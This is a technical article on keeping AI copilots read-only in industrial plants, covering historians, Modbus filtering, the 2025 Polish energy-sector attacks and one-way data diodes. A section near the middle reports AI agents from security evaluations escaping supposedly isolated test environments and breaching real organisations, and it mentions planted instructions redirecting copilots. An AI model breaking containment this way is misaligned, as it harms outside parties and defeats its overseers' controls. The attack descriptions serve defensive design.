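# One-way gateways and zone architectures for read-only AI access to industrial plants

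## Plant control networks, historians and AI assistants

Power stations, refineries and waterworks run their physical processes through a control network, which consists of the controllers, operator stations and servers that measure the process and act on it. This equipment is called operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office computing. Plant owners now connect AI systems to the data from these networks to predict failures or let engineers ask questions in plain language, and most of that work requires only reading. Commands sent to the network move physical equipment, so many owners want proof that an AI system with access to plant data cannot send anything back. One family of designs offers this proof in hardware, using links that carry data in only one direction. The value of that proof depends on where the AI system is located in the plant and what counts as reading and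 writing there.

### From the pump to the business network

A pump that circulates cooling water might have an electric motor to turn it, a flow meter on the discharge pipe, and a vibration sensor on the bearing housing to detect early signs of wear. Engineers commonly sort the equipment around such a pump into levels using the Purdue model, which starts at the machinery and ends at the corporate network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the Purdue model among the models for dividing up a plant's network. The guide has been under revision since NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

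| Purdue level | What stands there | At the example pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, flow meter, motor drive, discharge valve |
| 1 | Controllers, often programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | The PLC that sets the motor speed |
| 2 | Operator stations and supervisory control systems | The screen that shows flow and vibration, and on which an operator changes the desired flow |
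| 3 | Servers for the whole site | The database that holds the pump's past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Maintenance planning, purchasing, management reports |

The pump runs on a control loop between the two lowest levels. The flow meter sends its measurement to the PLC, which compares it with the setpoint (the flow the operator wants), calculates a new motor speed and sends that to the drive. Then the cycle starts again. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes gas turbine controllers that typically run through their logic every few tens of milliseconds. Operators work one level up, where they watch the process, answer alarms and adjust setpoints. Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and actuators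 used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers used to keep these systems entirely separate, but some modern ones exchange data with the control system.

Levels 0 to 3 make up the control network. Many plants place a demilitarized zone (DMZ) between Levels 3 and 4. This buffer network holds servers that both sides use, so that office machines and control equipment never connect directly. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so an office computer at Level 4 should not be able to open a connection to the pump's PLC at Level 1.

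Actual plants don't always follow the levels in the table. NIST notes that remote field sites often have their own dial-up or wide-area connection for diagnostics and repair, and that internet-connected industrial sensors can create new traffic between the plant and cloud services. If the pump's vibration sensor is one of these, its readings may reach a vendor's server without passing through the levels in order.

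### What the historian holds

A historian is a database that stores time-stamped process measurements. A typical record consists of a tag (the name of one measuring point), a time and a value, for example "bearing vibration at the pump, 14:05:10, 3.1 millimetres per second". A historian can also store events, alerts and alarms, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques and their targets. Large sites often have several local historians, which collect data from their parts of the plant and pass it to a historian for the whole site.

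OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists the uses of historian data as troubleshooting after incidents, process optimization, records for regulators, quality control, predictive maintenance and management reporting. Some users work in the control room and others in an office, possibly in another city. The historian is therefore awkward to place, because it has to collect data from controllers and get it to the business network. The MITRE entry describes historians as often running remote services that users outside the control network can reach. Many vendors have built their software to transfer data to the business network, so that office systems need not query the database inside the control network.

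The pump does not depend on the historian. If the database stops, the PLC keeps regulating the flow, and overwriting yesterday's vibration reading does not change today's motor speed. This separation is useful for AI access because a system that works from the historian's records needs no connection to the PLC.

### Analytics and copilots

Plants used computers for analytics such as vibration monitoring long before language models. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Sensors send recordings to a database on a schedule or when something looks abnormal. Software extracts features from each recording, such as vibration at the frequencies that a damaged bearing race produces, and raises an alarm when a feature passes a threshold set by an analyst.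 The analyst then looks at the signal and, if the fault is real, writes a note or a maintenance order. These systems miss few faults but raise many false alarms; Löwenmark and colleagues put the share of informative alarms below 20%.

They add a language model that can look up the machine's structure, old notes and sensor recordings. An analyst could ask which bearing faults have worsened most since last week. For the example pump, the answer might list recordings and two similar cases from past years, and suggest inspecting the bearing at the next stop. A person decides whether to act on the suggestion.

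A copilot is an AI assistant, usually built on a language model, that answers questions and gives advice to operators or engineers. Vendors sell copilots as products. ABB, for example, advertises its Genix Copilot as answering natural-language questions over shop-floor and enterprise data, for executives as well as engineers. Fu and Gabriel, who work at the turbine maker GE Vernova, built one to find out why a plant has shut itself down. In a replay of an October 2025 shutdown, their assistant traced the protection signal back through the control logic to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate analysis of historian data found that the valve had not moved: the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. The diagnosis used only stored data and a copy of the control logic.

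In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, place predictive models typically at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This split is practical because many of the largest models run in a vendor's cloud, and the maintenance orders and purchasing records that a copilot combines with sensor data are already on the business side. Data a few minutes old is also usually good enough for a question about bearing wear. Language models are poorly suited to control loops because their answers may be too slow and may differ when the same question is repeated.

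The pattern has exceptions. At the two gas power plants where GE Vernova's assistant runs, site policy forbids data from leaving the plant, so the model runs on a single on-site server and reads from the historian and alarm server there. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* presents a copilot integrated into the company's control platform, with access to live operating conditions. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o received live temperatures, pressures, flows and pump speed from a research testbed for small reactors. A one-way link between Levels 3 and 4 does not separate an AI system from the controllers if both are below the link.

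### Reading and writing

In a plant, reading means obtaining a value without changing the process, and writing means changing something that a controller acts on. Plants use many protocols for both. One is OPC UA, a standard in which a server, sometimes running on the PLC itself, presents a list of variables that other software can read, monitor or overwrite.

Writes to the example pump come in three forms. A setpoint change alters the PLC's target flow. A start or stop command switches the motor on or off. A download of control logic replaces the program in the PLC, including any rules for stopping the pump when vibration gets too high. That program can be large. The report that Fu and Gabriel exported for one gas turbine controller has 168,220 rows, one for each connection point on the controller's function blocks.

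A harmless write and a serious one can look much the same in network traffic. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a Siemens PLC over OPC UA and gave them separate tools to read a variable, overwrite it and adjust it by some amount. They later moved the design to a spray-coating machine, where the model changed the spraying speed by writing to one variable and started the whole coating sequence by writing "Apply Coating" to another.

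On the Siemens PLC, five models were each given 50 synthetic commands and carried out between 90% and 98% of them correctly. Most of the errors were lost minus signs. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10 because it passed 10 to the adjusting tool instead of −10. Another model, asked for an increase of 20, ran the tool twice and produced an increase of 40. This was a bench test with models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors. It still shows that a model can reverse an ordinary command even when nobody is attacking the system.

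If the cooling pump's vibration were climbing and an engineer asked for 10% less flow until the bearing could be inspected, the same slip would raise the setpoint by 10%. The PLC would speed up the motor, as programmed, and put more load on a worn bearing. An unwanted stop would cut off the cooling water, and whatever it cools would heat up until someone intervened or its own protection shut it down. An unwanted start against a closed discharge valve would churn and heat the trapped water and could ruin the seals, and an unwanted start during a repair could injure the fitter. A bad logic download might be the worst of these, since it could remove the vibration shutdown while the operator's screen still looked normal.

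Plants have defences against such errors, whoever makes them. Controllers can reject a setpoint outside fixed limits, operators notice a pump that speeds up for no reason, and an independent safety system may stop the process in time. But a setpoint within those limits can still be wrong, and new control logic can change the limits.

Some researchers want language models to have write access to control systems. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), the models issue actuator commands to a physical greenhouse testbed. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) is more cautious, judging that such models currently work best as a backup assistant in control rooms. Plant operators who take this view want a read-only copilot, but "read-only" can mean several quite different arrangements.

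### Three meanings of "read-only"

The weakest way to keep a copilot read-only is to rely on an instruction. Its prompt contains an instruction to give advice and never change a value, but the tools and network connection for changing values remain in place. Protecting the pump from the copilot then depends on the model following the instruction every time, even when it misunderstands a request or reads a document in which someone has planted a contrary instruction. Removing the write tool helps, though perhaps less than it appears to, because in the design by Hofmann and colleagues the prompt also contains the machine's connection details. If those open an account with write access, other software could still use it.

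Read-only by permission puts the check outside the model. The copilot logs in with an account that has no right to write, and the server refuses any attempt to do so, whatever the model outputs. The GE Vernova assistant appears to use this approach, since Fu and Gabriel describe a read-only configuration in which it cannot write to the control system or take control action. This is much better than relying on a prompt, but it assumes that the account was set up correctly, that nobody has widened its rights since, and that the server's software has no flaw that lets a request bypass the check. An ordinary read also requires a path into the control network, because the copilot's server has to send a request for the pump's vibration, and software controls what may travel along that path.

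The strictest arrangement has no physical path for writes to the control network. Data leaves through a unidirectional gateway, whose hardware, in NIST's definition, is "physically unable to send any information at all back". No account on the receiving side can control the pump, whatever its permissions, because no message from that side reaches the control network. Read requests can't get through either, so the copilot can use only the data the plant sends out.

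That is a real restriction, and a plant whose copilot already uses a properly limited account may see little reason to accept it. What protection does the missing path add if the account already lacks write permission?

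## Read-only access enforced by software, and how it fails

How much protection a plant gains by removing the path into it depends on how likely the permission checks are to fail. Few plants rely on a single check. A copilot may have to use an account with limited rights, and its requests may have to pass a firewall, a filter that inspects industrial messages, and a rule about which side may open a connection. All of these controls are software, and each works only while certain conditions hold.

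### Read-only accounts

An OPC UA server can set an account's permissions for each variable, so the copilot could read the pump's flow and vibration while only the operator's account could change the flow setpoint. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US government bodies, lists read and write permissions for individual data points among the ways to isolate parts of a control network.

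A read-only account fully protects against the sign errors that Hofmann and colleagues recorded, because the server rejects the write whether or not the model's number is correct.

People widen permissions for ordinary reasons, though, such as getting a new report to work. The login also has to establish who is asking, but CISA notes that operators in some plants share privileged accounts. If a copilot's server stores the password to one of those accounts, the copilot's own read-only account protects very little. Many companies keep their list of users in a central directory such as Microsoft's Active Directory. If the office and the plant share a directory, an intruder who takes it over from the office side can grant any right to any account. CISA advises against linking the office and the plant in this way, and recommends a separate directory for plants that use Active Directory in the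 control network.

A historian has its own connections to the controllers. An intruder who takes over the historian server can do whatever those connections allow, without needing the copilot's account.

CISA is most doubtful about read-only arrangements for remote access. Plants often intend remote access only for monitoring or emergency changes, but CISA believes they cannot enforce that limit without privileged access management, which is software that stores the passwords for privileged accounts, grants access for a limited time and records what people do with it. A copilot that runs in a vendor's cloud and logs in to the plant is also a form of remote access.

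Some equipment has no accounts to restrict. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, so a controller may accept commands from any machine that can reach it. The plant then has to control which machines can reach the controller, usually with a firewall.

### Firewall rules and the Modbus example

Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still widely used, illustrates the limits of a simple firewall rule. A client sends a request, and a server, here the pump's PLC, carries it out and replies. In Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), each request starts with a function code, a one-byte number that identifies the requested action, followed by bytes that give the details.

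Suppose the PLC keeps the flow setpoint in a holding register (a 16-bit memory cell that clients can read and write) at address 107, and the present value is 100 cubic metres per hour. Over an ordinary network, a request to read the setpoint and a request to lower it to 90 would look like this:

| Part of the message | Read the setpoint | Lower it to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| TCP port | 502 | 502 |
| Header | 7 bytes | 7 bytes |
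| Function code | 3 (read holding registers) | 6 (write single register) |
| Register address | 107 | 107 |
| Last two bytes | 1, the number of registers to read | 90, the new value |

The read request and the write request are both 12 bytes long and go from the copilot's server to the same port on the PLC. Function code 16, which writes several registers at once, also uses that port. An ordinary firewall rule matches the sender's address, the receiver's address and the port. If an engineer lets the copilot's server reach the PLC on port 502 to read the setpoint, the same rule lets the server write to the PLC. A rule about direction wouldn't help, because read and write requests both enter the control network.

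Modbus has two data types that clients can only read, discrete inputs and input registers. However, Modbus-IDA lets each manufacturer decide how these types map onto the device's memory, and says it is very common for all Modbus data types to overlap. The same memory cell could then be read-only under one name and writable under another, so an engineer would have to check the manual for each device.

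The port rule is still worth having because it blocks every machine that isn't on the list. It works only if no broader firewall rule lets other traffic through and the network behind the firewall has the layout the engineer assumed. CISA warns that plants misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive rules. The copilot's server must also stay secure, since an intruder who controls it sends traffic from the permitted address. Finally, the firewall is itself a computer with software flaws, administrator accounts and a login page.

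### Filters that inspect the messages

Unlike a port rule, a protocol filter checks the function code inside each message. Modbus-IDA's *ModbusNews* (2008) announced what it called the first commercial security module made to do this for Modbus over TCP. The vendor, Tofino Security, says its product compares every command and response with a list drawn up by the plant's controls engineer. Such a filter lets the copilot's request with function code 3 reach the pump's PLC and blocks the one with code 6.

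It's safer to permit a few reading codes and block everything else than to list the writing codes to block, because such a list can easily miss some. Codes 6 and 16 are the two best-known ways to write a register, but code 22 changes selected bits in a register and code 23 writes and reads registers in one transaction. Codes 5 and 15 switch single-bit outputs, which on our pump might include the motor's start command. Manufacturers may also define their own functions under codes 65 to 72 and 100 to 110, and the same code may do different things on different devices.

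A filter must also interpret each message exactly as the PLC does, and it can check only the protocols it was built for. CISA notes that some vendors use proprietary protocols that monitoring tools cannot easily decode. Many controllers also have a web page for settings or a separate service for loading new logic, and a Modbus filter has no effect on either if the firewall leaves them reachable.

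Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a secured version of the protocol that runs on port 802 and uses digital certificates to confirm the identity of both client and server. Ordinary Modbus has no way to check who sent a command. The secured version fills this serious gap, but its encryption also prevents a filter between client and server from inspecting messages unless the plant gives it the means to decrypt them. This problem may not come up often, since CISA finds that plants frequently leave secure versions of such protocols switched off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working.

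### Connections that only the plant may open

A plant can also refuse every connection that starts outside its control network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with agencies from six other countries, advises plants to open all connections from inside that network. The firewall then needs no open inbound port, so an attacker who scans the plant from the internet finds nothing to connect to.

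An outbound-only firewall rule allows only plant machines to open connections, but data can still flow in both directions. To open a TCP connection, two machines exchange three short messages, after which either can send data to the other. The sender also depends on acknowledgements, because TCP resends whatever the receiver has not confirmed. The firewall therefore keeps a record of each connection that a plant machine has opened and lets the return traffic through.

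The historian's export program might connect to the copilot's cloud server every minute to upload the pump's vibration readings. The server normally replies with a short confirmation, but it could also use the open connection to send a list of further tags to upload, a new configuration or a software update. If the export program only checks for a confirmation and ignores the rest, very little can happen. If it installs updates that arrive this way, the cloud server can change software inside the plant. A flaw in the code that handles replies could unintentionally have the same effect.

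Attackers exploit this property. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes an example at a large Polish heat and power plant in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026). Intruders ran a program on an internal workstation that opened a connection to an outside server. They could then send traffic back through the workstation to other machines in the organisation's network. A ban on inbound connections would not have stopped this, though a short list of permitted outside addresses might have.

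Some users outside the plant need to reach equipment inside, for example a vendor repairing a controller. NCSC recommends relaying such sessions through an intermediary in the DMZ, so that the equipment is never exposed to the internet. Security then depends on the intermediary, and NCSC calls for it to be actively updated and to use modern authentication.

### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

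The heat and power plant was one target in a coordinated campaign. On 29 December 2025, during a spell of frost and snowstorms, the same attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. They got in through each farm's boundary device, a FortiGate, which combines a firewall with a gateway for remote logins over a virtual private network (VPN). CERT Polska found that each VPN login page was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second factor. Some of the devices had also had known security flaws in the past, sometimes for long periods.

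Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments. This didn't help, because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that kept the segments apart. They probably used those rights to obtain a VPN account with access to every segment. CERT Polska adds that they could have changed the configuration to give themselves the same access if no such account had existed.

Once inside, the attackers targeted the remote terminal units, the controllers through which the grid operator monitors and commands a substation. Most farms used Hitachi units with a default account that could replace the firmware. The attackers used this account to load corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly. At farms with Mikronika controllers, they deleted the controllers' files. They also disabled protection relays in two cases and reset the converters that link serial equipment to the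 network. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that the campaign had also reached a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. Once inside the network, the attackers tried several account names on the login page of the plant's firewall, tried again three days later, and failed both times. They had entered the network by another route, which took investigators more than three months to reconstruct.

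The attackers started at the boundary device of a wind farm and from there logged in to a cellular router that connected the farm to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. A WAGO controller at the heat and power plant was on the same network. It still had its default administrator password and was connected to the plant's control systems. The attackers spent about a week exploring, then stopped three Siemens PLCs and set passwords on them so that staff could not restart them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the control logic from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. At first the plant blamed its contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time.

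In this case, the grid operator had required its traffic with the wind farm's substation to pass over a serial link with a narrow industrial protocol, and the farm complied. But the router also had an ordinary network port for administration, and nobody had set requirements for it. CERT Polska found that the underlying fault, a mobile network that let any connected device contact any other, was common among the Polish companies it surveyed. A one-way link at the plant's main boundary would also have left this route open.

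The attackers got into these energy sites through firewalls and remote-access devices, not through a copilot, but a copilot's read-only access usually depends on the same kinds of equipment. If a firewall restricts the copilot to one server and one port, an attacker who gains administrator rights on the firewall can remove that restriction.

### When the outside user is an AI agent

A copilot may itself send unwanted traffic, either because an intruder controls it or because the model pursues its task in a way nobody intended. Two developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) had reached real systems from test environments thought to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to agents from one of OpenAI's cyber security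 evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

These incidents happened while developers were testing the models' skill at attacking computers, not on plant networks. A copilot that answers questions about bearing wear has a different task and usually far fewer tools, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often one would try to get around a restriction. They are more relevant to how much an owner should trust a boundary made of configuration settings, because some of the people who set up the tests got the settings wrong despite having strong reasons to keep the tests contained.

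An AI system can also weaken the boundary just by being installed. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and its partners, warns of new points of attack, especially where the AI system adds a path that can be reached from the internet. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on site, and giving the operator control over when AI features are on. Even perfect read-only access carries some risk, because collecting plant data in one place helps an attacker plan a targeted attack.

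### The case for software, and for zero trust

Many plants accept these weaknesses and reasonably find software barriers adequate, because permissions can be as fine or as coarse as the plant needs and are easy to change. An administrator can let the copilot read 200 tags today, add ten more next week and withdraw them all if something looks wrong. A vendor's engineer can have write access for a two-hour maintenance window. If the plant later wants the copilot to adjust one setpoint within narrow limits, an administrator can change a permission without rebuilding the network.

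Software can also record every request, and traces of an attack are easier to spot on a control network than on an office network because the same machines exchange the same kinds of messages every day. CISA regards this regularity as an advantage for detection. At the large Polish plant, security software on the computers detected and blocked the attackers' data-destroying program, even though the attackers already had privileged accounts in the central directory.

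Zero trust is the most developed version of this position. Its premise is that an intruder may already be inside the network, so a machine's location there is no reason to trust it. The system therefore keeps checking each user's identity and circumstances. In a plant, the copilot's server could have its own identity, be allowed to read only certain tags, and lose access when its behaviour changes. For people who connect from outside, CISA recommends a hardened machine in the DMZ as the only entry point, a second factor at login, and access that expires.

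As part of its zero trust approach, CISA advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for its security, because people bridge the gaps and a false sense of isolation leaves everything behind them exposed. The second Polish plant had this weakness, with a sound firewall but a default password on a controller behind it. CISA considers hardware compatible with zero trust, and its guidance lists data diodes with firewalls and secure gateways as tools for dividing a control network.

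CISA also considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office zero-trust methods wholesale in a plant. Older controllers may be unable to check identities, so the plant has to put the check in front of them. Emergency access must always work, so the plant has to keep at least one powerful account that bypasses the normal restrictions. Installing a security update can require a shutdown, and some equipment stays in service for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting it.

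The Polish farms were arguably a weak test of software barriers. A second factor at login and no default passwords would have made the attack much harder. But some of the evidence suggests that better settings might not have been enough. The company that installed the wind farm's cellular router had replaced the default password, and the attackers logged in anyway. CERT Polska could not establish whether they had obtained the new password or used a flaw in the device. Some of the Hitachi units could check the digital signature on new firmware, but no farm had switched the check on. CERT Polska notes that a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it.

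An owner who relies on software can therefore show only that the copilot could not write on the day somebody tested the settings. To keep that assurance, the owner must test again after every update, new rule and change of contractor, including at unmanned sites that engineers seldom visit. An owner with enough skilled staff and a process that can survive a wrong setpoint may reasonably accept software enforcement. If the pump cools something that cannot go without water for long, the owner has more reason to want a one-way boundary that no one can reverse by changing a setting.

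## How a one-way link works

A one-way link lacks the parts needed to send data back into the plant, so changing a setting cannot reverse it. An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each end has a transmitter, which turns electrical signals into light, and a receiver, which turns light back into electrical signals. A one-way link has only a transmitter on the plant side, one strand, and a receiver outside, so even an intruder who controls every computer outside the plant cannot send light back through it. Waterfall Security's *Unbreachable Access to OT Data*, a vendor's product page, describes a laser on one circuit board and a photocell on another.

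The same hardware can protect secrets or machinery, depending on which way it points. Armed forces often point it into a secret network, so data can enter but nothing can leave. A plant points it out of the control network. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, base this second use on the Biba model, a formal account of data integrity from the 1970s. If a trusted system cannot receive information from less trusted ones, they cannot compromise it. Here the trusted system is the control network, which includes the cooling pump's PLC, and the copilot's server is one of the less trusted systems.

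The hardware can be simple. Story and den Besten built a one-way link from about $70 of parts: two media converters (small boxes that turn an Ethernet signal into light and back) and an optical splitter. Ethernet equipment normally won't send until it detects an incoming signal, so the splitter returns some of the sender's light to it. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

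That converter still contains a working transmitter, so someone who removed the tape and added a fibre would restore the two-way connection. A purpose-built product omits that transmitter, which makes it easier to prove to an inspector that the link is one-way.

### Physics or configuration

NordVPN's glossary entry *Data diode* mentions that some products use electromagnetic rather than optical links. A digital isolator, for example, is a chip that can pass a signal across an insulating layer using a magnetic field between two tiny coils. Each channel has a driver on one side and a detector on the other, so its direction is built into the chip. But many isolators combine channels that run in opposite directions, so an inspector has to check that the board contains no working channel into the plant.

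Programmable chips are harder to classify because the link's direction depends on how the chip is configured. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers define by loading a file. Dahlstrom and Taylor (2022), in *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes*, describe a one-way device with an FPGA between two network ports. The board has wiring for both directions. In the simplest version, the outbound circuit passes one type of packet, and the inbound circuit has no internal connections, so anything that arrives from outside stops there. The device runs no software that an attacker could exploit in the usual way. However, engineers can load new circuits through a third port, and Dahlstrom and Taylor present this flexibility as an advantage. Producing a new circuit is still harder than writing a new firewall rule.

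The same device can include a patented feature called Turnstile, which confirms to the sender that a transfer has arrived. The receiver sends an acknowledgement, the chip intercepts it, and a separate circuit generates a new one for the sender. Dahlstrom and Taylor's claim that no information passes from the outside to the inside seems too strong. If the sender gets a confirmation only after the receiver has sent one, the receiver controls whether and when it appears, which conveys a small amount of information. Sending a command to the pump this way would be very difficult, because something inside would have to be set up to detect it. But an owner who wants no inbound information at all should leave the feature out.

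A "software diode" is a computer or firewall with a rule that allows traffic in only one direction. Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a data diode, because an attacker could use a flaw in its software to change the rules.

| Design | What blocks inbound data | How data could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built optical link | No transmitter faces the plant | Someone at the device adds a transmitter |
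| Optical link from ordinary parts | Tape over a port, and no return fibre | Someone at the device uncovers the port and adds a fibre |
| Digital isolator | The construction of each channel | The board has a channel in the other direction, or someone adds one |
| FPGA | The circuit loaded on the chip | Someone loads a different circuit |
| Software diode | A rule | Someone changes the rule or exploits a flaw |

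### A home-made link in 2015

Most network software is designed to receive replies. In *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a paper for a certification linked to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Scott (2015) recorded what happens when the replies stop. He connected two laptops with two media converters and a pair of fibres, checked that they could exchange data, and unplugged one fibre.

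The link light went dark and Windows showed the link as disconnected, because a converter needs a constant light signal at its receive port. Scott bought a third converter just to supply that light, which raised the cost of the parts from $110 to $155. Packets now left the first laptop but did not reach the second. Computers on a local network normally find each other's hardware addresses by broadcasting a request and waiting for a reply. No reply could return over the one-way link, so Scott entered the addresses by hand.

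Scott then tried to send a file with TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. TFTP runs over UDP, which doesn't require acknowledgements, but TFTP adds its own. The program sent a packet, waited for a confirmation and gave up when none came. Scott wrote a replacement that waited ten milliseconds after each packet and sent the next one regardless. The sending and receiving programs also normally agree on a port for each transfer, so he had to fix the port in advance, which limited the link to one file at a time.

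The file arrived, but Scott's script could send only 512 bytes every ten milliseconds, or at most about 0.4 Mbit/s, and he considered the equipment unfit for critical industrial use. He thought the main obstacle for commercial products was that few control-system makers had approved them. Waterfall now advertises hundreds of connectors for industrial software, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. Scott also knew of no reported case of anyone getting data back through a data diode. That was somewhat reassuring, but few plants used the devices in 2015, and attackers had little reason to study them.

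### The protocol break

Scott rewrote TFTP, but a plant can't do the same for every program that exports data, and many of these programs use TCP. TCP cannot cross a one-way link because it needs a reply to open a connection and acknowledgements to keep sending. Commercial products therefore put a computer on each side of the link to act as the other end of the TCP connection for programs on that side.

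NIST's glossary entry *unidirectional gateway*, taken from the third revision of its OT security guide, SP 800-82, defines such a gateway as a combination of one-way hardware and software that "replicates databases and emulates protocol servers and devices".

Sources disagree about these names. NIST's *Data Diode*, an entry from the same guide, treats "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a data diode. Waterfall, however, cites NIST for a distinction between the bare hardware and the complete gateway. Its competitor Owl Cyber Defense (2020) claims that "unidirectional gateway" was coined for products that fall short of the certification standards for true data diodes. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the terms are defined, and a buyer learns more from asking which parts a device contains than from its name.

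A vibration reading from the pump might cross a gateway as follows:

1. The historian's export program opens a TCP connection to a proxy, a computer on the plant side that stands in for the outside server. The proxy completes the opening exchange and acknowledges the data.
2. The proxy takes the reading out of the TCP connection, combines it with others and adds a sequence number and a checksum, which is a value calculated from the data to reveal errors. It sends the result across the fibre as a UDP packet.
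3. A second proxy outside checks the packet and puts its contents in order.
4. The second proxy opens a new TCP connection to the replica historian, a copy of the plant's database, and delivers the reading. The replica's acknowledgements go to this proxy and no further.

Engineers call this a protocol break, because no TCP connection runs from one network to the other. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the same arrangement for Modbus and DNP3, another industrial protocol, and adds that the software may encrypt the data.

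The export program's acknowledgement now confirms only that the plant-side proxy has the reading. The outside computer may be switched off. To reveal such failures, the plant-side proxy can send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals even when there is no new data. If heartbeats are due every second, the outside proxy can raise an alarm when five in a row are missing. Without heartbeats, a broken link could look like a pump whose vibration has not changed. The alarm sounds only on the outside, so someone has to call the plant.

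Story and den Besten saw this kind of failure when they tested UDPcast, a free program for one-way transfers. In one trial, the receiving program was still waiting after several hours, apparently because it had missed the message that announces a transfer. It stopped only when they ran the sending program again.

### How much data goes missing

The outside proxy can tell from sequence numbers which packets are missing, but it cannot request them again. Suppose a plant sends 50,000 measurements a second, each 100 bytes long including its tag, time and value. That is 5 million bytes a second, or 40 Mbit/s. A UDP packet in an ordinary Ethernet frame can carry 1,472 bytes of data, enough for 14 measurements. The plant therefore sends about 3,571 packets a second, or 308.6 million a day.

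If one packet in a million disappears, the daily loss is:

308.6 million × 0.000001 ≈ 309 packets, or 4,320 measurements

That is a tiny part of the day's 4.32 billion measurements, and a few missing vibration readings rarely change a judgement about a bearing. But a compressed file may be useless if one packet is missing, and an entry missing from an alarm log could be the one an investigator needs.

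The simplest protection is to send every packet twice. The data is then gone only if both copies disappear. If the losses are independent, the chance of this is one in a million times one in a million:

308.6 million × 0.000000000001 ≈ 0.00031 packets a day

At this rate, the plant permanently loses one packet about every 3,240 days, or nearly nine years. In exchange, the stream grows from 40 to 80 Mbit/s, excluding packet headers. Many products could carry that easily, since *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes written with AI assistance, gives a range of 10 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s.

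The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the two copies are lost independently. Packets tend to be lost in bursts, and a burst that removes the first copy may also remove the second if the second is sent immediately afterwards. If the second copy disappears in half of the cases where the first does, the plant still loses about 154 packets a day. Even if it disappears in only 1% of those cases, the plant loses about three packets a day instead of one in nine years.

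Story and den Besten measured such bursts by comparing the packets sent and received in hundreds of thousands of trials. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow. The operating system stores arriving packets in a small buffer until the program reads them. If the buffer fills while the program is busy writing earlier data, the system discards the packets that arrive next. The remaining losses occurred deeper in the system or in the hardware, and amounted to about one packet in 50 million. These were also clustered, with up to 109 packets missing from one transfer.

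At our plant's rate, 109 consecutive packets take about 30 milliseconds, so sending the second copies one second later would protect against a burst of that length. Story and den Besten use a similar method in their program, pydiode, which by default sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the group. Each packet carries its number within the group, and the transfer ends with a checksum of all the data, so the receiver can detect anything still missing.

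Forward error correction needs less extra data than sending every packet twice. Suppose three packets contain the numbers 5, 7 and 4, and a fourth contains their sum, 16. If the second packet disappears, the receiver can calculate it as 16 − 5 − 4 = 7. The fourth packet adds 33% more data instead of 100%, but the receiver cannot recover two lost packets this way. Real codes use more elaborate mathematics. In one UDPcast setting, every 128 data packets come with 32 extra ones, enough to rebuild up to 32 missing packets in that group.

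Story and den Besten compared these methods on two small Linux computers. For each setting, they sent one gigabit of random data 10,000 times and counted the transfers that arrived without errors.

| Program | Protection | Transfers without an error |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% |
| UDPcast at 750 Mbit/s | None | 76.99% |
| UDPcast at 750 Mbit/s | 32 extra packets for every 128 | 100% |
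| lidi | 2% extra data (the default) | 99.29% |
| lidi | 50% extra data | 100% |
| pydiode, no speed limit | Every packet sent once | 99.62% |
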